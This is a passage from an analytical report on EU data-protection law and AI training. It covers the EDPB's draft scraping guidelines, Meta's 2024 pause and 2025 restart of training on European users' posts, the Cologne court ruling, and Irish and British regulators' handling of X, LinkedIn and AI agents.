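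Giving so much weight to the host's choices also creates another problem. A platform can block outside scrapers so that it can sell one AI company a licence to the same posts, and its users would gain little. When an employer or a relative posts someone's details on an open site, that person never chose the site's policy.

This overlap with the 2023 statement does not prove that the statement influenced the draft. The EDPB cites neither scraping statement in the draft's 77 paragraphs. The only joint statement it cites is the 2026 one on AI-generated images, in a footnote supporting the point that scraping must have a lawful purpose. The Dutch guidelines of May 2024 do not cite the 2023 statement either, though it was less than a year old. The known citations are by the 2024 signatories, who referred readers to the Dutch guidance and the British consultation. Regulators applying the same law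 to the same technology could easily have arrived at similar advice independently.

### Sensitive data

The EDPB offers developers a way around the problem with sensitive data that the Dutch regulator identified. It relies on *GC and Others*, a 2019 case in which the Court of Justice held that the prohibition on using sensitive data also applies to search engines, but only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A search engine had to act when someone asked it to remove a result, but did not have to check every page in advance.

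The EDPB thinks this reasoning can extend to AI developers who collect sensitive data incidentally, if their activity is similar to a search engine's in the relevant ways and they cannot reliably detect the data beforehand. These developers must filter what they collect, delete sensitive data as soon as they find it, test whether people can extract it from the model, and monitor the system's output after release. The EDPB stresses that this is not a general exemption.

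The comparison between training a model and running a search engine is open to dispute. In 2024 Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens saw large differences, because a search engine does little more than help people find pages, while a scraper usually analyses what it collects. It thought the Court of Justice might one day allow some leniency at the collection stage for scrapers that reliably remove sensitive data before using the rest. The EDPB's approach goes further, since it also covers data that gets past the filters and into the model. Yet the EDPB itself notes that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model, whereas a search engine can remove a link. If the Court rejects the comparison, the Dutch objection will again apply to large-scale scraping.

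### Reactions to the draft

Law firms read the draft as allowing scraping under demanding conditions. Slaughter and May welcomed its practical steps but wrote that "the bar remains high". Reed Smith highlighted the duty to publish detailed notices and help people exercise their rights, including by letting them opt out before their data is collected. In *Thought for the week*, an opinion piece for a privacy professionals' association, Hengesbaugh told companies to prepare for greater expectations of data minimisation, transparency and accountability.

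The draft itself gives some support to the complaint that such rules are unworkable. The EDPB concedes that it is "not obvious" how a company can account for personal data when it does not know whose data it has, but says the company must do so anyway. Some of its advice also conflicts. It advises developers to prefer official sources such as government registries to keep data accurate, but to consider leaving out registers where anyone can look up a person's address, to protect people. It also advises them to filter out phone numbers during collection and to check before training that phone numbers are correctly formatted.

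A more serious problem is that developers cannot easily tell which of their precautions will count in the balancing test. The EDPB says that measures the law already requires do not count as extra protection. Yet its list of extra measures includes pseudonymising data and excluding sensitive sources, both of which it also recommends under data minimisation.

The draft's final example offers one fairly clear route to compliance. In it, a developer of a text generator uses only freely accessible pages where people have manifestly made the content public themselves. The developer also respects copyright objections, limits the model's tendency to memorise and repeat its training data, names its sources and helps people exercise their rights. The EDPB says such a developer would generally pass the balancing test. A developer that took the example literally would have to discard much of the material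 that language models normally learn from, because the web is full of news reports, staff pages and posts about other people, and a scraper cannot reliably tell who published what about whom. Critics who want stricter rules could still object that the example approves training without anyone's consent.

### A proposed change to the GDPR

EU legislators may settle part of the argument before the courts do. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital law. In October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a position that supports treating AI training on personal data as a legitimate interest, according to Security.NL's *EU-lidstaten voor het trainen van AI op gegevens van EU-burgers* (2026).

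According to noyb, this would place AI companies' profits above people's fundamental rights. Its founder, Max Schrems, called it the biggest gift member states had ever given American technology companies. Noyb says the change would cover data that people entered decades ago, and that companies would automatically win the balancing test. The Commission's original proposal was narrower because it still allowed people's rights to outweigh the company's interest. If the final law keeps that provision, it will mainly codify what the tennis ruling and the EDPB have already accepted about commercial aims.

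In March 2026 a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, also decided to examine the proposal's effect on fundamental rights, including its changes to the lawful bases and to the rules on sensitive data. The Council still has to negotiate a final text with the European Parliament and the Commission.

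## Meta's pause in training AI on European users' posts

The EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping do not cover companies that train AI on their own users' posts. In June 2024, Meta planned to do this with Facebook and Instagram posts from across Europe. It paused the plan when regulators asked it to and carried it out eleven months later, without any regulator having issued an order or a fine.

### The 2024 plan

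Meta wanted to train its Llama language models on adults' public posts, comments, photos and captions, starting on 26 June 2024. It told its lead authority, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), about the plan that March, according to the DPC's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). In *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (2024), Fratta, a Meta privacy policy director, wrote that the company relied on legitimate interest and had sent Europeans more than two billion notifications and emails since 22 May, with a link to an objection form. He added that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data.

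On 6 June the privacy group noyb (2024) filed complaints in eleven European countries. It argued that Meta needed users' consent because the EU Court of Justice had rejected the company's claim to a legitimate interest in using personal data for advertising. It also called the objection form a farce because users had to log in and give personal reasons. The two sides also disagreed about what the plan covered. Noyb read Meta's new privacy policy as allowing it to use non-public data from as far back as 2007 for any kind of "AI technology", while Fratta wrote that Meta would train its models on public content.

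Noyb asked the eleven regulators to use the GDPR's urgency procedure, which lets a national regulator impose a temporary halt without waiting for the lead authority. The EDPB can then decide for the whole EU.

### Why Meta paused

At first the DPC seemed satisfied. It told Euronews (*Meta faces complaints in 11 countries over data use for AI*, 2024) that Meta had already delayed the launch after enquiries "which have been addressed". Yet on 14 June Meta announced a pause. In an update to his post, Fratta said the company was disappointed that the DPC had asked it, on behalf of Europe's privacy regulators, to delay the training. The Data Protection Commission's *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024) described the pause as Meta's own decision after "intensive engagement". The law firm Freshfields (2025) likewise wrote that Meta "voluntarily postponed" the training, which was legally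 true because nobody had ordered the delay.

On the day of the pause, noyb (2024) attributed the DPC's change of mind to the complaints and to pressure from other regulators. Noyb has an interest in taking the credit, but Fratta's remark that the DPC was acting for the other regulators supports noyb's account. Norway's regulator had already said on 4 June that the plan's legality was doubtful. The DPC later said it had found several problems after reviewing its first correspondence with Meta. Both accounts may be true, although the DPC's does not explain why it had sounded satisfied shortly before.

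Fratta warned that without local data Meta could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience", and said the company could not yet launch its Meta AI assistant in Europe. But according to Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), the assistant launched there in March 2025, two months before the company began training on Europeans' posts, so the pause cannot be the whole reason for the delay.

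### The British restart

The ICO made a separate request for the UK. On 14 June, the ICO's *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024) welcomed Meta's agreement to "pause and review" its plans. On 13 September, the ICO (2024) announced that Meta was resuming its plans, with a simpler way to object and more time to do so.

In *Building AI Technology for the UK in a Responsible and Transparent Way* (2024), Meta welcomed guidance from the UK regulator, the ICO, "supporting" its use of legitimate interest. But the ICO said it had not given regulatory approval and that Meta had to ensure and demonstrate that it was complying. The ICO could therefore still act later, but British users had no ruling on whether the training was lawful.

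The campaign group Open Rights Group wrote in *ICO fails UK Meta users* that it had urged the ICO to investigate and to issue a binding order against training without opt-in consent. In reply, the ICO pointed to the changes Meta had made and repeated that it had given no approval.

### What the EDPB's opinion allowed

On 4 September 2024 the DPC asked the EDPB for a formal opinion, to get a common position from Europe's regulators. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) followed on 17 December. It covers AI models in general and does not rule on Meta's plan.

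The EDPB accepted that legitimate interest can be a lawful basis for training if the developer meets the usual three conditions in each case. People's expectations depend partly on whether their data was public, what relationship they have with the company and which privacy settings it offers. A company cannot assume that users expect AI training just because its privacy policy mentions it. The EDPB also noted that in an earlier Meta case, the Court of Justice had doubted whether "product improvement" could justify using data on such a scale.

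The EDPB's examples of extra safeguards include replacing real names and email addresses with fake ones, and leaving time between collecting a dataset and using it so that people can exercise their rights.

The DPC had also asked what happens to a model if its developer trained it unlawfully. The EDPB left the choice of remedy to national regulators. But it said the unlawful training should not affect later use of the model if the developer has made the model truly anonymous, meaning the chance of extracting anyone's personal data from it is insignificant. This test is demanding, but a developer that meets it may be able to keep a model it trained unlawfully.

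For Meta, the opinion meant that it could go ahead without consent if it persuaded the DPC that its safeguards were good enough.

### The 2025 restart and the Cologne ruling

Meta announced on 14 April 2025 that training would start on 27 May. The DPC consulted the other European regulators and recommended further changes, but did not prohibit the plan. It required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked.

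A German consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May, according to Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025). Because these were urgent proceedings, the judges made only a summary assessment, and Meta had to show only that its factual claims were more likely true than not.

In the judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, the judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in building an assistant adapted to regional habits. The association suggested less intrusive alternatives, such as training on synthetic data or only on people's conversations with Meta's AI. The judges found no alternative reliable enough. They considered web scraping much more intrusive, because Meta's safeguards for its own users would not apply.

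The pause helped Meta in court. The judges held that people who posted after 26 June 2024 could expect AI training because Meta's original notice had given that start date, even though Meta had withdrawn the plan. They found no such expectation for older posts. They observed that social networks, including Meta, often protect users' posts against scraping, which gave users less reason to expect AI training. But they still allowed Meta to use the older posts because users could object or make them private.

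This remedy does not help people who appear in somebody else's posts, because only the account holder can object or change the settings. Schools, nurseries and companies cannot object for their accounts. The judges acknowledged the gap, including for photos of children that adults post, but thought the training posed little danger of concrete harm.

The judges also accepted that the dataset would contain sensitive data, such as information about health. They held that the GDPR's exception for data that people have clearly made public covered facts users had published about themselves. For facts about other people, they drew on the 2019 search engine case that the EDPB later used in its draft guidelines, and held that the ban on using such data would apply only once the person concerned asked Meta to remove it. This is the most vulnerable part of the judgment, and the judges said that a full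 trial might require a reference to the Court of Justice.

The DPC's informal supervision also helped Meta in court, even though it had produced no formal decision. The judges saw no reason to depart from safeguards that they said the EDPB had developed partly with Meta's project in mind, and they noted that the DPC had chosen to monitor the training rather than ban it.

Hamburg's privacy commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, took part in the hearing. He agreed that Meta could in principle use recent posts, but preferred 27 May 2025 as the date from which users could expect this. According to heise's *Urgent decision*, the judgment is final, though either side can still bring main proceedings.

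### What the pause changed

The pause delayed the training by eleven months and made it easier for users to refuse.

| | Plan of June 2024 | Launch of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis | Legitimate interest | Legitimate interest |
| How users refuse | Objection form | Objection form, or making posts private |
| Notice | Four weeks, according to the DPC | About six weeks |
| Form | Three clicks away, according to Meta | Easier to use, available in the apps and open for over a year |
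| Material | Adults' public content | Adults' public content and their interactions with Meta AI |
| Safeguards | Not described in Meta's notice | Updated de-identification, and filters on training data and outputs |

Meta's final plan covered more data than its 2024 plan. Meta added people's questions to Meta AI, which Fratta had mentioned only as a future possibility, and did not give up any major category. The 2024 plan had already excluded private messages between friends and family, and the accounts of under-18s.

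Noyb's main objection also still stands, since some 400 million Europeans, by its count, have to act to keep their posts out of the training data. The DPC did not say in its 2025 statement how many people objected, so it is hard to tell whether the improved form made much difference. The de-identification and filters may matter more, since they also protect people who never saw a notice, but the Cologne judges noted that nobody claimed these measures made the data anonymous.

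### X, LinkedIn and the commitments of 2026

In August 2024, two months after Meta's pause, the DPC took a tougher approach to X, which had already begun training its chatbot, Grok, on Europeans' public posts. The DPC applied to Ireland's High Court for an order against the company. X agreed to suspend its use of the disputed data. In September it made that commitment permanent, and the DPC ended the case. Fortune's *EU privacy group None of Your Business files complaints* (2024) reported noyb's concern that nobody knew what had happened to the data X had already used. Meta's case did not raise that problem because Meta had paused before training began.

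LinkedIn's suspension of training on British users' data that September resembled Meta's pause more closely, because the ICO achieved it without going to court.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) explains its method in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. Companies voluntarily present a product to the DPC before launch, and the DPC identifies risks and recommends changes. This supervision is separate from its formal inquiries. The DPC reports a significant increase in these consultations about AI, partly because of generative AI. The report's eight charts cover the number of consultations, the technologies involved and the legal issues behind the DPC's recommendations, but none shows how often a company changed or dropped a plan.

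On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) reported in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had planned to train models on data from people's private messages. The data would have come from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user and may have access to the user's email or chats. After the DPC intervened, the companies promised not to do this. Several also made promises about sensitive data, though talks on this continue.

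These companies gave up an entire source of training data, which Meta did not do in 2025. The DPC also took a firmer legal position, saying that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR, partly because the other people in a conversation probably do not know that an agent is reading it. The DPC never said in its statements on Meta's public posts whether that training was lawful.

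But the DPC is describing its own success, and it does not name the companies or say how many were involved. Outsiders cannot check whether these companies keep their promises. The DPC still reminds people of their right to opt out for other kinds of training data.

### The link to the joint statements

The joint statements on scraping probably did not cause Meta's pause. Meta says the DPC requested the pause, but the DPC signed neither statement, and the second, which contains the passage on AI, came out four months after the pause. A platform that uses posts it already holds is not scraping, although the AI passage covers that practice too. Meta, the DPC and the ICO did not mention either joint statement in their announcements about the pause and the restarts. The second statement was available before the 2025 restart, but the DPC attributed Meta's revised proposal to the EDPB's opinion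 and to feedback from the DPC itself and other European regulators.

The 2023 statement may have had some indirect influence. The ICO and Norway's regulator had both signed it, and the signatories were discussing scraping with Meta at about the same time. These contacts and shared thinking may have helped the regulators respond quickly, but there is no public evidence of this.

Meta more likely paused because it knew the regulators could enforce their request. The DPC had already fined it over scraping. Noyb, whose complaints asked for an immediate halt, says its actions against Meta have led to fines of more than €1.5 billion. Unlike Clearview, Meta also has a lot to lose in Europe, where it has hundreds of millions of users and an EU headquarters in Dublin. X's undertaking, which it gave after the DPC had gone to court, shows that the threat of enforcement was real.

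Legal power alone cannot explain why Meta agreed to pause. Many signatories of the 2023 statement could also enforce their laws against Meta, yet their general list of safeguards produced no change that outsiders can identify. In June 2024 the DPC and the ICO asked one company, Meta, to postpone one project less than two weeks before it was due to start, so anyone could see whether it complied. Agreeing was also easier for Meta than it would have been for a company that had finished training, because Meta had no model to withdraw and could try again later.
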